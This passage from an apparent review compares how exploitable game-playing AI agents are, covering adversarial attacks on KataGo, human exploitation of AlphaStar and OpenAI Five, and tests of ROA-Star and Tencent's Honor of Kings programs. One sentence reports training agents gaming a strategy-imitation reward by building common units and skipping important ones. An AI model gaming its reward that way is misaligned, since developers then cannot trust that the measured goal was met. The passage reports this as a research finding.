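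| Vision transformer | Ring | – | 78% at 65,536 |

More search always reduced the attacker's win rate, but by very different amounts. For the newly trained attacker, eight times as much search cut the win rate from 81 to 4 percent. For the larger ring, sixteen times as much cut it only from 75 to 56 percent. How well search protects a given program may therefore depend on the trick used against it.

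Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from capturing a stone in return. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. Training an attacker against a program that searches more also takes more computing power, because each training game takes longer. But training the new attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. A human expert could carry out the ring attacks against both the retrained KataGo and the vision transformer.

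Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack was easy, but new attacks kept appearing. They suspect self-play is the cause. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also trained mostly against programs like themselves, so if the suspicion is right, giving them search would have left the cause in place.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which saves computation by looking for situations in which an agent plays badly instead of training an opponent for it. The method does not depend on how the agent works, so researchers could in principle use it to compare the same agent with and without search.

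### Other differences between the programs

Comparing AlphaStar and OpenAI Five with KataGo and DeepStack cannot isolate the effect of search, because the programs differ in so many other ways.

Both players in Go can see the whole board, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five lost some games to attacks and heroes they could not see. DeepStack's method handles hidden information in poker, where it only has to consider 1,326 possible private hands. A StarCraft opponent could have far more possible combinations of armies and buildings out of sight. A search that assumed the wrong ones might rate a bad move highly.

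The programs also differed greatly in how strong they were compared with human players. KataGo is far better than any professional, so a person who beats it regularly has almost certainly found an exploit. AlphaStar's final version was about level with the Grandmasters it met, so many players could beat it just by playing well. OpenAI Five had a larger advantage over people than AlphaStar did, but only in the restricted version of Dota 2 that it played.

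Searching ahead during play would not have removed some of the limits on the real-time programs, such as AlphaStar's camera and action limit or OpenAI Five's scripts for buying wards. KataGo has no comparable limits and can play any legal move.

KataGo was also trained differently from AlphaStar. It used search to choose its moves in training games, and its network learned to imitate the results of that search. KataGo therefore benefits from search even when it plays without it, which may be why it is still about as good as a top-100 European player. AlphaStar wasn't trained this way, but in training it played against exploiters, agents trained to find its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league like AlphaStar's may produce more robust programs than plain self-play, which would give AlphaStar an advantage in that respect.

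Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the first KataGo network to be attacked took the equivalent of about 21,700 days on one graphics processor. AlphaStar's twelve league agents each trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, or about 16,900 chip-days in total. These figures are hard to compare because the chips run at different speeds and a day of StarCraft training is not equivalent to a day of Go training.

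Access may have mattered most, because anyone can download KataGo and play it as often as they like. The ring attacker was trained for about 2,200 processor-days, with access to KataGo's network throughout. Players of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could play only the games that DeepMind and OpenAI offered. If researchers could have trained an attacker against AlphaStar's final version for as long, they might have found weaknesses that no ladder player noticed.

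DeepStack's professional opponents had more attempts, but luck made it hard for them to learn from the results. Over 3,000 hands, the margin of error on a player's winnings before the luck adjustment was at least 575 in either direction, more than eleven times the winning margin that professionals consider sizeable. A player who exploited a modest weakness would have struggled to tell from the results that it was working, whereas a StarCraft player could see AlphaStar's army turn round after a single raid.

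### Were the programs without search more exploitable?

| System | Search during play | Access | Repeated defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final ladder version | None | 90 anonymous games | No opponent could keep replaying it; attacks with buildings next to its base won 14 of 18 games |
| OpenAI Five, Arena version | None after the draft | Public for 78 hours; 7,257 competitive games | One team won ten games in a row |
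| KataGo | Up to 10 million visits per move in tests | Free to download; unlimited games | A trained attacker won 72 to 100% of games before the repairs; a human expert won over 90% against a public bot |
| DeepStack | New solution at each decision | 33 professionals, up to 3,000 hands each | None established; local best response also lost |

The evidence does not show that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were more exploitable than programs that search. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The ten-win streak in the Arena suggests at least 0.19 for OpenAI Five. Rerun raised that minimum to 0.48, though it was probably just a better player. Nobody played AlphaStar's final version often enough under suitable conditions to produce a comparable figure. These figures are minimums from very different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the programs, but KataGo's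 result shows that search does not reliably keep exploitability low.

The evidence better supports the claim that people found weaknesses more easily in the real-time programs than in KataGo. MaNa needed six games, and the Arena teams had one weekend. KataGo came out in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they published their attack in 2022. Search may be part of the reason, since it removes many simple mistakes that a person might notice. But KataGo was also so much stronger than its human opponents that they rarely had a chance to test an unusual plan from a good position.

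The evidence also does not show that the lack of search caused the losses. The test of KataGo with different numbers of visits comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the program and the attacker stayed the same. Search lowered the attacker's win rate from 100 to 72 percent, which supports the idea that it helps. But the attacker was not retrained for each amount of search, so a better-adapted one might have won more often.

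The missing experiment for AlphaStar is to have the same group of players play the same agent repeatedly, with search on and with search off. I expect search would prevent many of the mistakes that hurt AlphaStar within seconds, such as walking into Lurkers, but help less with poor scouting or a bad choice of army.

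## Have later real-time game agents closed the gaps?

Later agents have closed some gaps, but the published tests don't show that any of these agents is hard for people to exploit. ROA-Star, a StarCraft II agent from 2023, learned to look for the hidden early attacks that often beat AlphaStar. When three professionals played it 20 times each, it won most of the early games, but two of them caught up. In 2020, Tencent's program for the mobile game Honor of Kings won 97.7 percent of 642,047 public games. The published results don't show whether many teams beat it once each or a few teams found a weakness and beat it repeatedly.

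### Rerun was stronger, but was it harder to exploit?

OpenAI had a much better Dota 2 player, called Rerun, within a few months of the Arena. During the ten months that OpenAI Five trained, its developers had changed the network or the game more than 20 times, each time carrying over what the program had already learned, a process they called surgery. They began training Rerun on 18 May 2019 to test how much time surgery had saved.

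Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI Five did and won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of that program. Berner and colleagues stopped training Rerun because they only wanted to confirm that their final set-up could match the older program. They thought it would have kept improving.

This was a large gain in strength, but such gains are weak evidence that an agent is harder to exploit. The final OpenAI Five beat its 2018 version in 99.9 percent of games, yet it lost ten games in a row to one team in the Arena. Neither version used that team's plan of splitting up, turning invisible and avoiding fights, so the final version could beat the older one without having an answer to it.

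Rerun learned through the same kind of self-play as OpenAI Five, in the same final environment. It may have learned to defend its base better, or had the same trouble with invisible heroes. Games against the ten-win team could have tested this, but "Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports no games between Rerun and people.

### Giving the exploiters assignments

AlphaStar's successors in StarCraft II are more informative because one group set out to fix its weaknesses and tested the result on people. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent, the Chinese company behind Honor of Kings, presented an agent called ROA-Star at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. Like Liu, they had watched AlphaStar's ladder replays and seen Grandmasters beat it with cannon rushes.

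Huang and colleagues thought that AlphaStar's weaknesses came partly from its exploiters. In their own copy of the league, the exploiters gradually stopped finding ways to beat the main agent. DeepMind had also seen its main exploiters' ratings fall, and had taken this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues suspected instead that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that remained. An exploiter that starts from imitation of human play and explores freely is unlikely to stumble on a plan that beats an already strong opponent.

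ROA-Star therefore gives most of its exploiters a specific strategy to work on. Huang and colleagues grouped similar strategies from 120,938 human games and kept 193. They described each one by its first 20 buildings and units and some totals for the game. Whenever an exploiter restarts, the league assigns it one of three roles.

| Exploiter | Share of restarts | Starts from | Strategy it receives | What it should find |
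|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned, as in AlphaStar | 20% | Imitation of human play | None | Any weakness |
| Exploitative | 30% | The current main agent | One of those with which the main agent wins most | Weaknesses in controlling units |
| Explorative | 50% | Imitation of human play | One of those that the main agent carries out least accurately | Weaknesses in strategy |

The exploiter keeps its strategy until the next restart, so it has time to become good at playing it. This matters most for the explorative exploiters, whose strategies the main agent has not learned to play and so may rarely have faced.

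To get agents to follow unfamiliar strategies, AlphaStar's method rewarded them for making their list of buildings and units similar to a target list. Huang and colleagues found that agents could earn much of this reward by making the common units and leaving out the important ones. The researchers instead gave explorative exploiters credit only for correct items before the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed them towards the item they had missed.

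The ROA-Star team tested AlphaStar's rewards and its own method on six unusual strategies. With AlphaStar's rewards, the exploiters never produced the last item on any strategy's list. With the new method, they produced it 50 to 80 percent of the time once they had got everything before it right. ROA-Star's exploiters also found more varied strategies than those in the team's copy of AlphaStar's league, including attacks from buildings hidden outside the attacker's own base.

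### Learning to scout

The other change addressed AlphaStar's poor scouting. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to predict what the agent can't see. It uses the enemy units and buildings seen so far to estimate how many of each type the opponent has, what the opponent is researching, and whether important buildings are somewhere unusual, such as next to the agent's base. ROA-Star receives this network's summary of the opponent along with its ordinary observations.

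The same network provides a reward for scouting. During training, the computer knows what the opponent really has, so it can measure how wrong the predictions are:

$$H(t) = -\sum_i y_t^{(i)} \log P_t^{(i)}$$

Here y is 1 for a true possibility and 0 for a false one, and P is the probability the network assigned to that possibility. H is therefore large when the network assigned the truth a low probability. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward equal to the largest fall in H during that time, or nothing if H did not fall.

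Suppose an opponent is secretly building cannons near the agent's base and the network gives this a probability of 10 percent. That possibility adds 2.30 to H. If a worker then finds one of the buildings and the probability rises to 60 percent, the possibility adds 0.51. The agent receives the difference, 1.79, as a reward for the discovery, which AlphaStar's training did not provide.

ROA-Star is not punished when H rises, because an opponent's army becomes harder to predict as the game goes on.

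In 2,000 games between two agents that had each trained for five days, the one with opponent modelling (a prediction network and a scouting reward) discovered new enemy buildings sooner than the original. Huang and colleagues also tested both agents against four fixed strategies. Against an attack with Stalkers, the original won 22 percent of games and the agent with opponent modelling won 52 percent. Against the other three strategies, which included hiding a building for invisible units outside the base, opponent modelling raised the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

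### How ROA-Star did against other programs

Huang and colleagues compared ten days of ROA-Star's training with ten days of AlphaStar's method on the same computers. Each resulting main agent then played 100 games against each agent from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar's method | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

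The averages are only 14 points apart, but the worst cases differ much more. One agent beat the copy of AlphaStar in 99 percent of games, so the copy's exploitability was at least 0.49. The lower bound for ROA-Star was 0.06.

This doesn't mean that ROA-Star's exploitability was close to 0.06. Many of its opponents in this test were exploiters from its own league, which it had trained against and the copy of AlphaStar had never played. A fairer test would be to train a new attacker against each finished agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

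The copy was also much weaker than the AlphaStar that played on the ladder. At ROA-Star's training speed, ten days allows about a twentieth of the steps that DeepMind's main agents took. ROA-Star's exploiters had at most 400 million steps before a restart, a tenth of DeepMind's limit for main exploiters. If the copy's exploiters had the same limit, they may have failed just because they were restarted too soon, so the experiment doesn't establish why the ratings of DeepMind's exploiters fell. It does show that assigned strategies help when computing power is limited.

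### Sixty games against three professionals

The full version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days and played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. Huang and colleagues did not have access to Battle.net, so they hired three professionals to play against it. Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players.

This was close to the experiment that Irpan's friends had wanted in 2019. Each professional played 20 games, ten on one day and ten a week later. They knew what they were playing, could choose any strategy, and could study replays during the breaks. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways of finding a weakness. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, while Cyan took a flat 100 per game.

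| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins–losses |
|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 10–10 |
| herO | 3–2 |
| Amateurs | 20–0 |

ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games against the three professionals, or 53 percent. Huang and colleagues report that its win rate fell as the players learned about it and tried more strategies, and that it won a best-of-five match against each player. If those matches were the opening games, Jieshi and MacSed each won at most two of their first five games, so each must have won at least eight of the remaining 15.

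Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star, because its final win rate was never below 50 percent. But that rate includes the games the professionals played before they had learned anything. A player who lost the first ten games and won the last ten would still leave ROA-Star with a 50 percent win rate. A better test for an exploit would be how often a player won after settling on a plan, and whether the plan kept working.

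Even so, the results are encouraging. Players of this standard had 20 attempts, replays and, in two cases, a financial reason to win, yet they did no better than tie overall. Huang and colleagues' supplementary video also shows ROA-Star scouting and stopping a professional's cannon rush. One successful defence in a clip chosen by the developers is weak evidence, but a cannon rush is the right attack to test.

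ROA-Star's results against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It won the first best-of-three 2–0 and lost the second 2–1.

The paper calls ROA-Star superhuman, but by these scores it was about as good as the professionals who had time to practise against it. Some of its strength may have come from speed. It averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, but its peaks are reported only as under 800, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding about 450 in combat. The two counts may not be directly comparable, so they don't show how large any advantage was.

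### Other StarCraft II agents

Other groups tried to improve on AlphaStar's league. *TStarBot-X* trained one main agent and eight exploiters for 57 days in 2020, in a league that grew to 583 agents. Its developers wrote some game knowledge into the program by hand. When the program saw enemy Lurkers, the underground units that AlphaStar's army had kept walking into, one rule called for an Overseer, a flying unit that can detect them.

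Huang and colleagues reported that StarCraft Commander, a 2021 agent, played about as well as professionals in tests against humans. But it had no limit on its actions and was far faster than a person, so it is difficult to tell good strategy from good control, as in AlphaStar's first matches.

In June 2022, the Chinese AI company SenseTime (2022) announced that its agent DI-star had matched top professionals after five weeks and 100 million training games. Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion, led the research. In another account of the demonstration, SenseTime rated DI-star at Grandmaster level. Neither gives scores, so DI-star's results cannot be compared with ROA-Star's.

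SenseTime also published DI-star's code and model. Anyone with a suitable computer could in principle play it repeatedly or train an attacker against it, as researchers did with KataGo. Either would be a much better test than a demonstration match.

### Honor of Kings and its much larger public test

Honor of Kings is a game of the same type as Dota 2. Tencent's researchers tested several programs on people, beginning with one-against-one play.

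At the ChinaJoy convention in Shanghai in August 2019, ranked players could win a $600 smartphone by beating a program called Tencent Solo. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu et al., 2019) reports that the program won 2,096 of 2,100 games over four days. It also won best-of-five matches against five professionals, each playing a hero they specialised in, and lost one of the 16 games.

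This looks very different from 2017, when amateurs quickly learned to beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot. The rules may partly explain the difference. OpenAI's games ended after two kills or one lost tower, so an early trick could go a long way toward winning. Tencent's games continued until one side lost its base, which gave the program time to recover.

Ye and colleagues also started both heroes in random positions during training, which may have prepared the program for some unusual openings. Three of its four losses came with Assassin heroes, which it used in about a fifth of its games, but four losses are too few to show a pattern. The paper doesn't report how the players who beat it played or how many attempts they had.

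The five-against-five version faced far more people. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that could play 40 heroes and had none of OpenAI Five's restrictions on items. Its developers trained it on four groups of ten heroes, then combined the results in one network and continued training with mixed line-ups. Like OpenAI Five, it used search to choose its heroes.

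Professional teams played 42 matches against Tencent's program over about ten weeks in early 2020. Its developers encouraged the teams to try different strategies, but the teams won only twice. From 1 to 5 May 2020, Tencent opened the program to players at about the game's highest rank and offered an honorary title and in-game rewards to those who beat it. People could play as often as they liked. The program won 627,280 games and lost 14,767.

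Speed does not seem to explain the result. The program averaged 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top human players, and took 193 milliseconds to respond.

The public test was 88 times as large as OpenAI Five's Arena, so its average win rate is more precise. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.66 to 97.74 percent. But the average doesn't show whether any one plan beat the program reliably. In an extreme case, every loss could have come from teams using a single plan that won nine games in ten. Those teams would have played about 16,400 games, or 2.6 percent of the total, and the average would be the same.

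The developers report the number of losses, but not how many teams won or how often any of them won again. Those figures would cover nearly 15,000 human wins, so they would be much better evidence about exploits than the Arena's 42 wins.

Research from inside Tencent gives some reason to suspect a weakness. In *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2021) write that programs of this kind learn a single strategy and that people can counter it "after several attempts effortlessly". They describe the earlier Honor of Kings program as gathering resources first, then fighting and attacking buildings, whatever its opponents did. However, their example is the team that beat OpenAI Five nine times (by their count) in the Arena, and they offer no comparable case from Honor of Kings.

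Du and colleagues tried to make the program's play more varied. They trained a network on matches between top players to predict where a team would go and what it would try to gain, usually about 30 seconds ahead. The program then sampled one of these goals and earned a reward for moving closer to it, while still learning how to move and fight. It could therefore play differently with the same heroes. This should make its plans harder to predict, but an opponent could still exploit a mistake it made in every plan.

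### How the tests compare

| Test | Program's record | Could people try repeatedly? | Evidence about exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, Arena, 2019 | 7,215–42 | Yes, for 78 hours | One team reportedly won ten in a row by split-pushing |
| Tencent Solo, ChinaJoy, 2019 | 2,096–4 | Not stated | No account of how people won |
| Honor of Kings, five against five, 2020 | 627,280–14,767 | Yes, for five days | No count of repeat winners |
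| DI-star demonstration, 2022 | No scores given | Not stated | None given |
| ROA-Star against three professionals, 2023 | 32–28 | Yes, 20 games each | Win rate fell as players learned; no single winning plan reported |

These programs cannot be ranked by their win rates, because their opponents, games and restrictions differed. OpenAI Five accepted players of any skill level, while the Honor of Kings program played only highly ranked players and ROA-Star played professionals.

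The 2020 Honor of Kings test is the clearest later case of open, repeated play against a program that people knew they were facing, though only high-ranking players could take part. The program kept a very high average win rate for five days. ROA-Star's test was closed and much smaller, but it is more useful for studying adaptation because the same people kept playing and had time to prepare between sessions.

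These results date from 2019 to 2023. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar's wins over professionals as a milestone in StarCraft II. Of the StarCraft II agents compared here, ROA-Star has the strongest detailed record in repeated games against people. Its wins and losses against professionals were close to even.
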